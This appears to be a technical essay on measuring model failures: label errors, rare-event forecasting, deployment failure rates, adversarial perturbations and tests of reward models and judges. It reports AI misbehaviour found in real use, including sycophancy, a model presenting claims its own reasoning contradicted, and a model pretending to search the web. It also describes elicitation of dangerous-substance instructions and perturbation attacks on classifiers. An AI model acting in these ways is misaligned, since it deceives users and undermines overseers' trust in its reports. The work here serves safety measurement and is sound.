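Five labels are too few to settle an item on which people disagree. Suppose 60% of people would call an item a contradiction and 40% would call it neutral. A majority of five random annotators will choose "neutral" 32% of the time. A model that answers "contradiction" will then be marked wrong even though most people would agree with it. Filters select items like this, which may be why annotators agreed less on the items that remained after AFLite filtering with strong models.

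Counting labels can't separate legitimate disagreement from error, since an annotator who disagrees with four others may have been careless or may have noticed something they missed. Weber-Genzel and colleagues therefore had four annotators label 500 ChaosNLI items, with more than one label allowed per item, and write a sentence justifying each label. The study produced 1,933 label-explanation pairs.

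The same four people came back two months later and judged whether each explanation supported its label. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) notes that they did this blind. The explanations included their own, so they could reject labels they had chosen themselves. A label that its author no longer accepts is probably an error. If several people accept the explanations for two different labels, the item supports both. GPT-4 was better at finding the errors than the other automatic methods, but worse than people.

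Disagreement is also common in the data used to train reward models. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a finding that people disagreed on more than 30% of the examples in two collections of preferences between answers, and that pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. A dataset that records only one preference per example doesn't show this disagreement. If people are evenly split between two answers, a reward model's choice will contradict the recorded preference about half the time, and a filter will count that as a mistake.

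With enough labels per item, a filter can do better by keeping only the items where the model chose an answer that very few people gave, say fewer than five in 100. That would exclude ambiguous items and most of the slips by individual annotators. It wouldn't help with questions that nearly everyone gets wrong, as can happen in specialist subjects, and hiring 100 experts to label each item would be expensive.

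### Blind checks and checks of successes

It is better if people who verify apparent failures don't know what the model answered. The Durham study shows how much a supplied answer can sway a checker, although its checkers were language models. Seven models looked for mistakes in 82 physics solutions that reached wrong answers. Yeadon and colleagues gave them the correct answer in one version, the solution's own wrong answer, described as known to be correct, in another, and no answer in a third. When given the wrong answer, the models reported mistakes in a share of solutions that was 66 percentage points lower than with the correct answer and 39 points lower than with no answer.

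When a false answer contradicted a sound solution, the checkers also became more likely to flag the solution as wrong. The share flagged rose by 58 percentage points, and the checkers usually reported a mistake partway through the reasoning. People may be less suggestible, but a tired reviewer checking a long derivation against a confident answer faces a similar temptation.

A blind checker solves the question without seeing the model's answer or the recorded one, then compares all three. Two blind checkers who reach the same answer provide strong evidence for it, especially if neither has used a model related to the one under test. The Yale reviewers came closest to this on CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, where they were instructed to outline an approach before reading any reference solution. Blind checking takes little effort for simpler tasks. People checking labels for Adversarial NLI roughly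 halved its apparent error rates in the later rounds.

Checkers should also review a sample of apparent successes, mixed in with the failures. If they see only failures, they can guess that the model disagreed with each label, even without seeing its answer. The successes also show how strict the checkers are. In HLE-Physics, the reviewers found fault with 88% of the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. If they had also found fault with only 10% of the questions it answered correctly, faulty questions would clearly explain most of the failures. A figure of 70% would suggest that the reviewers object to most physics questions, and the 88% would be much weaker evidence of why the model failed.

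A sample of successes also makes it possible to estimate the error rate of the whole set:

e = a·e_F + (1 − a)·e_S,

where a is the share of items the model apparently failed, e_F is the share of those with a fault, and e_S is the share of the apparent successes with a fault. For HLE-Physics, a is 98/202 and e_F is 86/98, so the first term alone is 43%. If reviewers checked 50 of the 104 apparent successes and found five faulty ones, the estimate for the whole set would be about 48%. That would have added a fifth to the number of questions they reviewed for HLE-Physics and the three public-source tests.

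## How often the model fails: inferring a rate

Correcting the labels in a filtered set leaves only real failures, but the set still doesn't show how often the model fails. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that two networks very similar to a new ResNet-50 had already misclassified, so the new network's accuracy of about 2% on the set doesn't mean that it misclassifies 98% of all photographs.

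A failure rate is the share of some population, such as all the dragonfly photographs on a website, that the model gets wrong. The yield is closer to a failure rate than the accuracy is, because it measures failures as a share of the whole candidate pool. But it means little without a description of the pool and the rule for counting a failure.

### The dragonfly yield

The filter for ImageNet-A kept 8,925 of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, a yield of 11%. This figure is an estimate of ResNet-50's failure rate on such photographs, but some errors make it too high and others make it too low.

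Some of the photographs probably have the wrong tag, and in others the insect is probably too small or blurred for anyone to recognise. The networks would be counted as failing on most of these, which makes the yield too high. The filtering rule has the opposite effect, because Hendrycks and colleagues kept a photograph only if all 20 predictions, ten from each network, were wrong. A classifier in ordinary use makes one prediction per picture, and the filter would have discarded some of the pictures it gets wrong because at least one of the 20 predictions was right. Nobody measured the size of either effect, so the true rate could be above or below 11%.

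The 80 photographs the researchers finally picked by hand give only a lower bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. Picking another 400 would have raised that bound to 0.6% without any change in the network.

Two random samples, one from the whole pool and one from the photographs that passed the filter, would have given a real estimate of the failure rate. Suppose people had checked 400 photographs from each and found a recognisable dragonfly in 360 of the pool sample and 240 of the filtered sample. The pool would then contain about 73,300 valid photographs (90% of 81,413), and the networks would have failed on about 5,400 of them (60% of 8,925). The failure rate would be 7.3%, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.6 points.

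This is still the rate of failing on all 20 attempts. To estimate the ordinary failure rate, the researchers could have run the classifier once on each of the 360 valid photographs from the pool and counted its mistakes. The filtered sample is useful for the stricter rate because only about 44 of 400 random photographs from the pool would have passed the filter, too few to estimate accurately what share of them were valid.

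Either estimate would apply only to dragonfly photographs from iNaturalist. A model's error rate on questions people write to fool it is even harder to interpret, because the pool is whatever questions the writers decided to try.

### Random samples with no failures

A random sample can limit the failure rate even if it contains no failures. If the model fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that n independent random inputs include no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

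p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%. A model with a higher rate would pass such a test less than one time in 20.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had OpenAI models write new replies in about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. One failure in that sample corresponds to a rate of 0.001%. But a kind of failure needs a true rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once, so one that never appeared could still occur at that rate.

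Ruling out unknown kinds of failure takes a larger sample. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues searched about 700,000 real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. The simple bound on the rate would be 0.0004%. However, they assumed that their automated audit would reliably notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. They could therefore rule out only kinds with a rate above about 0.003%, which would appear about 20 times on average in a sample of that size.

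The same calculation gives the chance that users will encounter a failure. Among N independent inputs, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

For a model that fails on 0.1% of inputs:

| Inputs | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 10 | More than 99.99% |

If a model fails on one in 1,000 inputs, a developer who tests it on 1,000 inputs has a 37% chance of seeing no failure. If a million people then use it once each, about 1,000 of them will see it fail. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about chatbots, which are used so heavily that behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent after release.

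Both formulas assume that the inputs are independent. A thousand frames from one video of a dragonfly are not independent, because the classifier will tend to get most of them right or most of them wrong. The chance of at least one failure is then lower than 63%, though any failures will come in groups. Finding no failures in those frames is also much weaker evidence of a low failure rate than the 3/n bound suggests.

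### Correcting for uneven sampling

Random checks waste a lot of work when failures are rare. Reviewers can instead check suspicious inputs more often than others and correct for this afterwards, as long as they know each input's chance of selection. If that chance is π, a failure counts 1/π times:

estimated rate = (1/|P|) Σ fᵢ/πᵢ.

Here |P| is the size of the pool, the sum covers the inputs that reviewers checked, and fᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

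Suppose a lightweight classifier marks 2,000 of 100,000 conversations as suspicious. Reviewers check a random half of the marked conversations and a random 1% of the rest.

| | Conversations | Checked | Failures found | Weight | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 2,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 2 | 600 |
| Other | 98,000 | 980 | 2 | 100 | 200 |

The estimate is 800 failures, or 0.8% of the pool, although 15% of the checked conversations were failures. It is sensitive to chance in the second row, where finding five failures instead of two would have raised the estimate to 1.1%. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for failures too rare to appear in their random samples.

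No weight can correct for inputs that had no chance of selection. Li points out that when a benchmark's rule removes items with certainty, reweighting the remaining items can't recover the excluded part. Let W be the excluded share of the pool, and let r_K and r_E be a model's failure rates on the kept and excluded items. Its overall rate is

r = (1 − W)r_K + W·r_E.

For the dragonflies, W is 0.89. If another network failed on 98% of the kept photographs, its overall failure rate could be anything from 11% to nearly 100%, depending on how it did on the excluded photographs. The yield works better for the two networks that did the filtering, because both networks' answers to the excluded photographs are known, and none of those photographs counts as a failure under the filter's rule.

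Testing the other network on a random sample of the excluded photographs would settle the question. Li recommends labelling such a sample when a benchmark's excluded items are otherwise inaccessible. Li compared ten widely used benchmarks with the populations they came from, and seven excluded between 20% and 99.97% of the items. One of these seven benchmarks tests whether models can predict missing links between word meanings. When Li restored the excluded word meanings, one of the 15 pairs of models changed order on one measure of accuracy.

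### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Random sampling becomes impractical for a failure that occurs once in a billion inputs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the risk by using inputs that can cause a failure but usually don't. A language model's answers vary, so a query that gets a harmless answer on one attempt may get a harmful one on another. The researchers call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability.

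If N queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to p_N, and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ).

This is the earlier formula without the assumption that every input has the same chance of failure. The result can be high even if every pᵢ is low, but much of the risk often comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities. A small test probably won't include the worst of those, so the method extrapolates to them:

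1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find S(ψ), the share of test queries that score higher.
3. Fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b.
4. Set S(ψ) to 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use, solve for ψ and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tails of very different distributions take one of a few standard shapes, and one of these gives a straight line here.

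In a made-up example, one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. A tenfold increase in queries has reduced the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that this continues:

| Share of queries | Elicitation probability of at least |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% (forecast) |

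Asking 1,000 such queries once each would almost certainly produce no failures. But according to the forecast, the worst query among 100,000 would probably produce a failure about once in 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. In most tests, the researchers scored each query by the probability of one specific harmful answer, which a program can calculate from the model's word probabilities without generating any answers. They used small sets of queries to forecast the highest probability in much larger sets.

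Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes tried, from 100 to 1,000 test queries and up to 90,000 in use, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average.

A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did worse, with estimates off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the main method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

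Looking for one specific answer misses responses that give the same instructions in other words. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers therefore sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a telling keyword. The forecasts were off by an average factor of only about 1.5. They were also right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of attempts.

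The method fits the line to only ten queries, so one unusual query can change the forecast a lot. The researchers forecast only for sets up to 1,000 times larger than the test set, whereas real services handle billions of queries. They also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, but people who want harmful answers change their queries when the first ones fail.

The method would need a further change to work on image classifiers. A classifier gives the same answer to a photograph every time, so its probability of failure on that photograph is either 0 or 1. Its confidence in a wrong class might work instead, but researchers would have to check that the highest values still follow a straight line.

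Newer methods try to find rare failures with less computation. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), Liu, Didier and colleagues periodically shift sampling towards unfinished answers that seem likely to end in the rare event. They found this more efficient and reliable than ordinary sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to score such estimates. An estimate of zero for a one-in-a-million event is almost perfect by absolute error but useless in practice, so the proposed score doesn't depend on the size of the probability and can penalise underestimates more than overestimates.

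### Rates from real conversations

AI companies can estimate the rates of more common failures directly from their users' conversations. The estimate depends on which conversations they include and on how well their software detects the failures.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed those that were clearly irrelevant, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. The most common severe problem was a reply that could distort the user's beliefs about reality, for example by confirming a delusion. It occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with this problem every day.

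With so many conversations, sampling error is only about 0.004 percentage points either way. The detectors' mistakes matter more. The screening step kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, and correcting for the ones it missed would raise the estimated rate from 0.076% to about 0.084%.

False alarms could have a much larger effect in the other direction. Suppose the true rate were 0.03%, and the detectors caught 90% of real cases but also flagged one in 2,000 harmless conversations. The measured rate would be about 0.077% (0.027% + 0.05%), and nearly two-thirds of the flagged cases would be false alarms. Sharma and colleagues found that more than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one severity level of a person's, but that doesn't rule out a false-alarm rate this high. By the 3/n bound, people would have to check about 6,000 harmless conversations and find none flagged to show that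 the rate is below one in 2,000.

The choice of conversations can change the rate just as much. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) took a random sample of a million conversations and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. About 38,000 of these asked for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found that Claude was sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree or praise, in 9% of them. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. The sycophantic guidance conversations made up about 0.5% of all 639,000.

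Anthropic also tested newer models on conversations in which earlier ones had been sycophantic. The new model had to continue from the old model's sycophantic replies as if they were its own. This test is useful for comparing models, but its failure rates don't apply to ordinary use, because an earlier model had already failed in every conversation.

Williams and colleagues' data show how large that difference can be. They measured misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, using GPT-5 Thinking as the detector. OpenAI also tests its models on "challenging prompts", taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. The results for GPT-5.4 were:

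| Disallowed content | Failures on challenging prompts | Failures in real use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.063% | 330 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 0.014% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.110% | 60 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 0.039% | 150 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 0.004% | 350 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.011% | None |

No single factor converts one column into the other. Violence was the second most common failure on the selected prompts but much rarer than sexual content in real use. The selected prompts can even give the wrong direction of change. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, failures involving violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the selected prompts but fell from 0.035% to 0.020% in real use. OpenAI likewise says in its system card for GPT-5.6 that error rates on another set of deliberately difficult tests "are not representative of average production traffic".

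GPT-5.4's most common misbehaviour in real use was presenting information as true when its own reasoning indicated otherwise. A detector flagged this in 0.32% of responses, but many of those flags may be false alarms, since the GPT-5.6 system card notes that the detector is less precise for this category. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data, and excluded business accounts and chats with attached files.

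In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues estimate rates before a release by taking the beginnings of recent conversations and having the new model write the next reply. Their forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. When the real rate changed by at least half, the forecast got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for forecasts based on the challenging prompts. Overall, though, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The worst forecast was for a habit of using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2.

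Researchers outside the company can make similar estimates from public conversations. Using WildChat instead of recent ChatGPT conversations raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Sheahan and Carroll found much larger errors for misbehaviour connected with tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat's mostly short chats.

OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has a 9.5% chance of including at least one case. A service with 100 million conversations a day would still produce about ten such failures a day.

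## What selected inputs show that perturbed inputs do not

Failure rates on real photographs and conversations show only how often a model fails on inputs that nobody altered to fool it. Most research on adversarial examples has instead measured how models respond to slightly altered inputs. A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

### One set of errors, two measurements

Let E be the set of all possible inputs that a model gets wrong, including pictures that no camera has ever taken. With a known candidate pool, selection can estimate how often real inputs fall in E:

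r = P(x is in E),

where x is a random real input. Perturbation tests estimate how often real inputs lie near E:

r_ε = P(some input within distance ε of x is in E).

Suppose two classifiers each label 10,000 photographs. Classifier A gets 100 wrong, and a tiny change to any of the others is enough to make it fail. Classifier B gets 1,000 wrong, but no tiny change affects its other answers. A perturbation attack succeeds on every photograph with A and on only 10% with B, although A makes a tenth as many mistakes on unaltered photographs. The only guaranteed relation between the two error rates is that r_ε, the rate under perturbation, can't be lower than r, the rate on unaltered inputs, because an input the model already gets wrong needs no alteration.

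The rate r is also easier to measure reliably than r_ε. A random sample with carefully checked labels gives r with a known margin of error. Estimating r_ε requires a search around each input, and a search that finds no error may have missed one. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that seemed to work until other researchers attacked them with better methods.

Selected failures also give people more to investigate. If a classifier misses a nail photographed on wood, the obvious next step is to check other photographs of nails on wood. Slightly altering a panda photograph so that the classifier labels it "gibbon" proves that the classifier can fail on an image very similar to the original, but not that a camera would ever produce that image. However, perturbation works from almost any starting picture, so it can find errors even when a large candidate pool contains none.

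### What attackers are free to do

Gilmer and colleagues reviewed more than 50 papers on defences against adversarial examples. Nearly all assumed an attacker who receives a random picture and may change it only slightly. The researchers looked for a real product or service whose attackers would face that restriction, and found no compelling example.

Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will put up with it. A spammer can design an image from scratch. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which is easier than computing a subtle pattern and works in any light. The limits on these attackers concern content; for example, the stream must still show the match.

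The researchers also attacked the best defence then available for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The defence had withstood small changes to every pixel, but it failed every time when they freely altered the background and left the digit clear. They could also defeat it without any knowledge of the network by drawing a line across the picture at a random angle, which took a median of six attempts.

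The test set attack, which uses unaltered test pictures, worked against every defence in the review because each defence got some of those pictures wrong. Many of the defences increased the number of these errors, which made the attack easier.

Hendrycks and colleagues used this argument to justify studying natural failures. An attacker who knows what kinds of scene confuse classifiers can imitate those scenes, and needs no access to the target network because the failures carry over to other networks. They concluded that an attacker does not need carefully computed perturbations.

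That is true only while the target model shares the known failures. An attacker using ImageNet-A would now rarely fool the strongest models. Imitating known failures also doesn't help someone who needs to get one particular picture past a filter, such as a harasser trying to post a compromising photograph of a specific person. That attacker has to alter the picture, although the change doesn't have to be subtle.

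Subtle changes have also become more useful to attackers since 2018. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, point out that people now ask chatbots about pictures and trust the answers. An obvious alteration would reveal the attack, but a subtle one gives the user no sign that the model has perceived something else. Gilmer and colleagues could not find a case of this kind, though most of their examples still hold.

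Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with part of the 2018 argument. The other co-authors thought that a classifier should be easier to attack if its errors cover a larger volume of possible inputs. Goodfellow replied that errors matter when they are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models, and that their volume is usually irrelevant. One early method computes a single altered version of each photograph. These altered pictures take up no volume in the space of possible inputs, yet most of them fool an undefended classifier.

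Goodfellow argues that the right balance depends on how common attacks are. A defence that adds one percentage point of error on ordinary inputs and removes 13 points on attacked ones lowers overall error only if more than one input in 14, or about 7%, comes from an attacker. The paper gives a similar figure, 7.1%, for a real defence, assuming attackers use exactly the kind of perturbation it was built to resist.

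### From errors in noise to the nearest error

A year later, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) made the main attempt to connect random errors with perturbations, in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They studied pictures with Gaussian noise, which adds to each pixel value a separate random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation s. The question is how far the original picture is from the nearest error if a classifier gets a share m of its noisy copies wrong.

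The answer is simple if the errors fill a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of a flat boundary. Let d be the distance from the original picture to that boundary. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the picture across it, and that part follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, however many pixels there are. The chance that it exceeds d is

m = Φ(−d/s),

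where Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below t. Solving for d gives

d = −s·Φ⁻¹(m).

If m = 1% and s = 0.1, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the nearest error is about 0.23 away, because Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. A colour picture 224 pixels wide and high has 150,528 values, so the typical length of the noise is s times the square root of 150,528, or about 39. The nearest error is therefore almost 170 times closer than a typical noisy copy. A change of length 0.23 spread evenly over the picture would alter each value by about 0.15 of one brightness level on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

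The gap comes from the number of dimensions. With three values instead of 150,528, typical noise would have a length of 0.17, less than the distance to the nearest error. With 150,528 values, typical noise has a length of 39, but almost all of it is in directions that don't affect the answer, and its component towards or away from the boundary is only about 0.1. An attacker who knows the right direction can make the whole change in that direction.

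Making errors rarer helps surprisingly little. With s still at 0.1, the formula gives:

| Share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.48 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.60 |

If one in a million random noisy copies of an input causes an error, a tester would need about three million copies for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Yet the nearest error is only about twice as far from the input as it would be at an error rate of one in 100. A directed search can therefore find an error very close to the input even when random sampling would rarely hit one.

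*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) had already linked error rates to distance on a simple artificial dataset. According to the 2018 paper on attackers, an adversary could reliably find errors on that dataset even in a model that failed on fewer than one random input in 100 million.

### Where the half-space fails

Real networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues compared the formula with measurements. They used several networks trained on ImageNet or CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then searched for the nearest error. Most results were close to the formula's prediction.

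The formula's estimate can still be far off for an individual picture. The classifier labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies of one panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. But a search for any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. This may not be a failure of the formula, since "indri" may have been a much more common label for the noisy copies than "miniature poodle".

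Part of the result holds whatever shape the errors have. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −s·Φ⁻¹(m) when m is below one half. With m = 1% and s = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies are within about 0.23 of an error.

This guarantee covers the noisy copies, not the original photograph. A classifier could be right about every picture within a distance of 38.96 from the original and wrong about all others. It would misclassify about 1% of noisy copies, the same error rate as before, but the nearest error to the original would be 38.96 away instead of 0.23. The claim about clean photographs therefore depends on how real networks behave.

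At least one network is an exception. An MNIST classifier with adversarial training resisted small changes better than an ordinary one but was less accurate in noise (78.2% against 96.9% at s = 0.3). It seems to have learned to treat each pixel as either black or white, which cancels small changes without making the classifier more reliable in general.

Geometry also leaves many errors unexplained. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) searched real image collections for the error regions that were hardest to reach with small changes. On CIFAR-10, they found a region that contained about 14% of the images, and only 29% were either inside it or could be moved into it by a small change. A classifier whose errors filled exactly that region would fail on 29% of images under attack. The best adversarially trained classifier they compared had a similar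 error rate on unaltered images but failed on 53% under attack.

A better classifier may therefore be possible, though Mahloujifar and colleagues don't know whether any training method could produce one. On MNIST the figures were much closer, at 8% and 11%, so geometry may explain most of the failures there.

The bigger limitation for natural adversarial examples is that Gaussian noise is itself an artificial alteration. The formula links errors on randomly noised pictures to errors close to the original picture. It doesn't link either kind to errors on photos of a nail on wood or a half-hidden butterfly, because those photos show different scenes rather than noisy copies of the same one.

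In tests by Ford and colleagues, adversarial training made a CIFAR-10 network better at handling noise and blur but worse at handling fog and low contrast. In the thickest artificial fog, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 77% for an ordinary network. With the contrast greatly reduced, the figures were 55% and 86%.

### Progress on one without the other

Taori and colleagues took the classifiers with special robustness training or extra data from their set of 204, and adjusted for each one's accuracy on ordinary pictures. Resistance to small perturbations had almost no correlation with how well these classifiers handled the new photographs in ImageNet-v2 (r = −0.05). Resistance to artificial blur, noise and weather had a slightly stronger correlation (r = 0.24).

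Adversarial training did help in one respect with video, where natural changes can also be small. One test scored a classifier on the worst of about 20 neighbouring frames. Adversarially trained classifiers were more consistent from frame to frame, and scored 6.7 percentage points higher on this test than their ordinary accuracy predicted. But adversarial training had also lowered that ordinary accuracy, and adversarially trained ResNet-50s still scored an average of 8.5 points below a normal ResNet-50 on the same test.

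*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) compares 55 models and reports that, among those with the same design, resistance to perturbations trades off against performance on natural variation. Adversarial training improved the first, while pre-training on more data or without labels improved the second.

If natural and perturbed inputs exposed the same weakness, models that overcame the natural failures should also have become hard to fool with small perturbations. The best accuracy on ImageNet-A has risen from 28% to over 90% since 2021, yet in May 2026 Zhang and colleagues reported success rates of 22–100% for small perturbations against six current vision-language models.

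The comparison is imperfect because the vision-language models are not the classifiers with the top ImageNet-A scores. There is also no matching figure from 2021, so we can't rule out that resistance to perturbations improved too. The comparison is still strong evidence that better recognition of difficult photographs doesn't remove vulnerability to perturbations.

Weakness to selected inputs and weakness to perturbed inputs aren't entirely separate, since adversarial training can lower or raise accuracy on ImageNet-A, depending on its form. But a developer can't use progress on one to measure progress on the other. For an evaluator that sorts ordinary holiday photographs, the failure rate on real inputs matters most. If people can gain from a wrong answer, the developer also has to search for altered inputs that cause one, even if that rate is low.

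*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) offers a possible reason for the difference. It compares the natural images that people recognise as a given class with all the images that a network confidently assigns to that class. The network's set has a far higher dimension, meaning that an image can vary in many more independent ways and stay in the set. Such a set is likely to pass close to almost any photograph, including photographs of other things. If this is right, training on more photographs could correct a network's answers on nearly all real pictures and still leave misclassified images close to each of them.

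## Selection against reward models and model judges

Researchers can collect the mistakes of reward models and model judges in much the same way as they collected the mistakes of ResNet-50. These mistakes also accumulate unintentionally, because a program that keeps the highest-scoring of many answers tends to keep answers that the reward model or judge overrated.

### Test sets for judges

Each item in a judge's test set is a question or instruction with two or more answers, one of which is better than the others. The judge is right if it picks that answer.

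Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, built LLMBar to test whether judges prefer an answer that follows the instruction to one that merely looks good. For the largest group in its Adversarial set, they took an instruction, found a similar one in the same collection, and paired a weak model's answer to the first with a more polished answer to the second. For other pairs, they had GPT-4 alter the instruction or asked it for an answer that looked good but was unhelpful. GPT-4 mostly failed at the last task, writing answers that were either correct or obviously wrong.

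Four judges based on ChatGPT then compared each pair in both orders, giving eight verdicts per pair. The researchers discarded pairs for which most verdicts were right and checked the rest by hand. ChatGPT, the filter model, scored below chance on the finished set of 319 pairs. Judges based on LLaMA-2-Chat and Falcon, which were not used for filtering, also scored below chance.

GPT-4 scored 73.1% with a plain prompt and 82.8% with the best one, which told it to prioritize following the instruction and had it write its own criteria and answer before judging. With the plain prompt, it scored 93.5% on LLMBar's Natural set, which has 100 pairs from existing datasets. The researchers edited some of these pairs so that one answer was clearly better.

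*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) used only unmodified answers. GPT-4o answered hard questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming several times each. The researchers kept the questions it got right only some of the time, and paired a right answer with a wrong one for each. They expected a model that answers a question inconsistently to have trouble telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

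Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results fit this. It scored 64.3% on the 350 pairs made from GPT-4o's answers but only 44.8% on pairs made from its own. GPT-4o also did slightly worse on Claude's pairs (53.9%) than on its own (56.6%), so Claude's pairs are probably harder in general, which would explain some of Claude's drop.

JudgeBench shows a judge each pair of responses twice, with the order swapped, and counts contradictory verdicts as wrong. A judge that tosses a coin each time would score 25%, and one that guesses once per pair and keeps its answer would score 50%. Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o as barely better than random guessing, which is true only in comparison with the second judge. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 80.9%.

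*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mixes ordinary mistakes with deliberate ones. Most of its 1,865 prompts come from unpublished conversations with chatbots. Each prompt has one good answer and three bad ones, except in a group of questions with many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The bad answers in mathematics are models' ordinary mistakes. Those in the "focus" group respond to a slightly different question, as in LLMBar. For factual accuracy, some answers are ordinary and others come from models told to make subtle errors.

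The factual items were hardest for reward models when all the bad answers were mistakes a model had made without being asked to. Reward models seem to be good at noticing errors made on request, so a test built only from such errors would overstate how reliable reward models are.

| Test set | Where the wrong answers come from | Selected using a judge's mistakes? |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, Adversarial | Mostly text chosen or written to mislead | Yes, ChatGPT's |
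| LLMBar, Natural | Existing answers, some of them edited | No |
| JudgeBench | Unmodified answers from GPT-4o | No, but GPT-4o had answered inconsistently |
| RewardBench 2 | Ordinary mistakes and deliberate ones | No |

RewardBench 2's factual items went through the opposite of a filter for mistakes, because the researchers kept only those on which two models agreed. GPT-4o labelled the answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the most accurate one, and roughly 30% of the items were dropped because the two disagreed.

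None of these sets strictly consists of natural adversarial examples, because none was built by selecting unmodified answers that a judge got wrong. JudgeBench could supply some, since o3-mini misjudged about 67 of its pairs, and people could check the labels on those pairs in a few days.

### Recent scores

Nandakishore (2026), in *CLM-as-a-Judge*, compared open evaluators on both of the newer sets, leaving out RewardBench 2's questions with many right answers.

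| Evaluator | JudgeBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B, a model judge | 61.1% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, a model judge | 61.5% | 73.2% |
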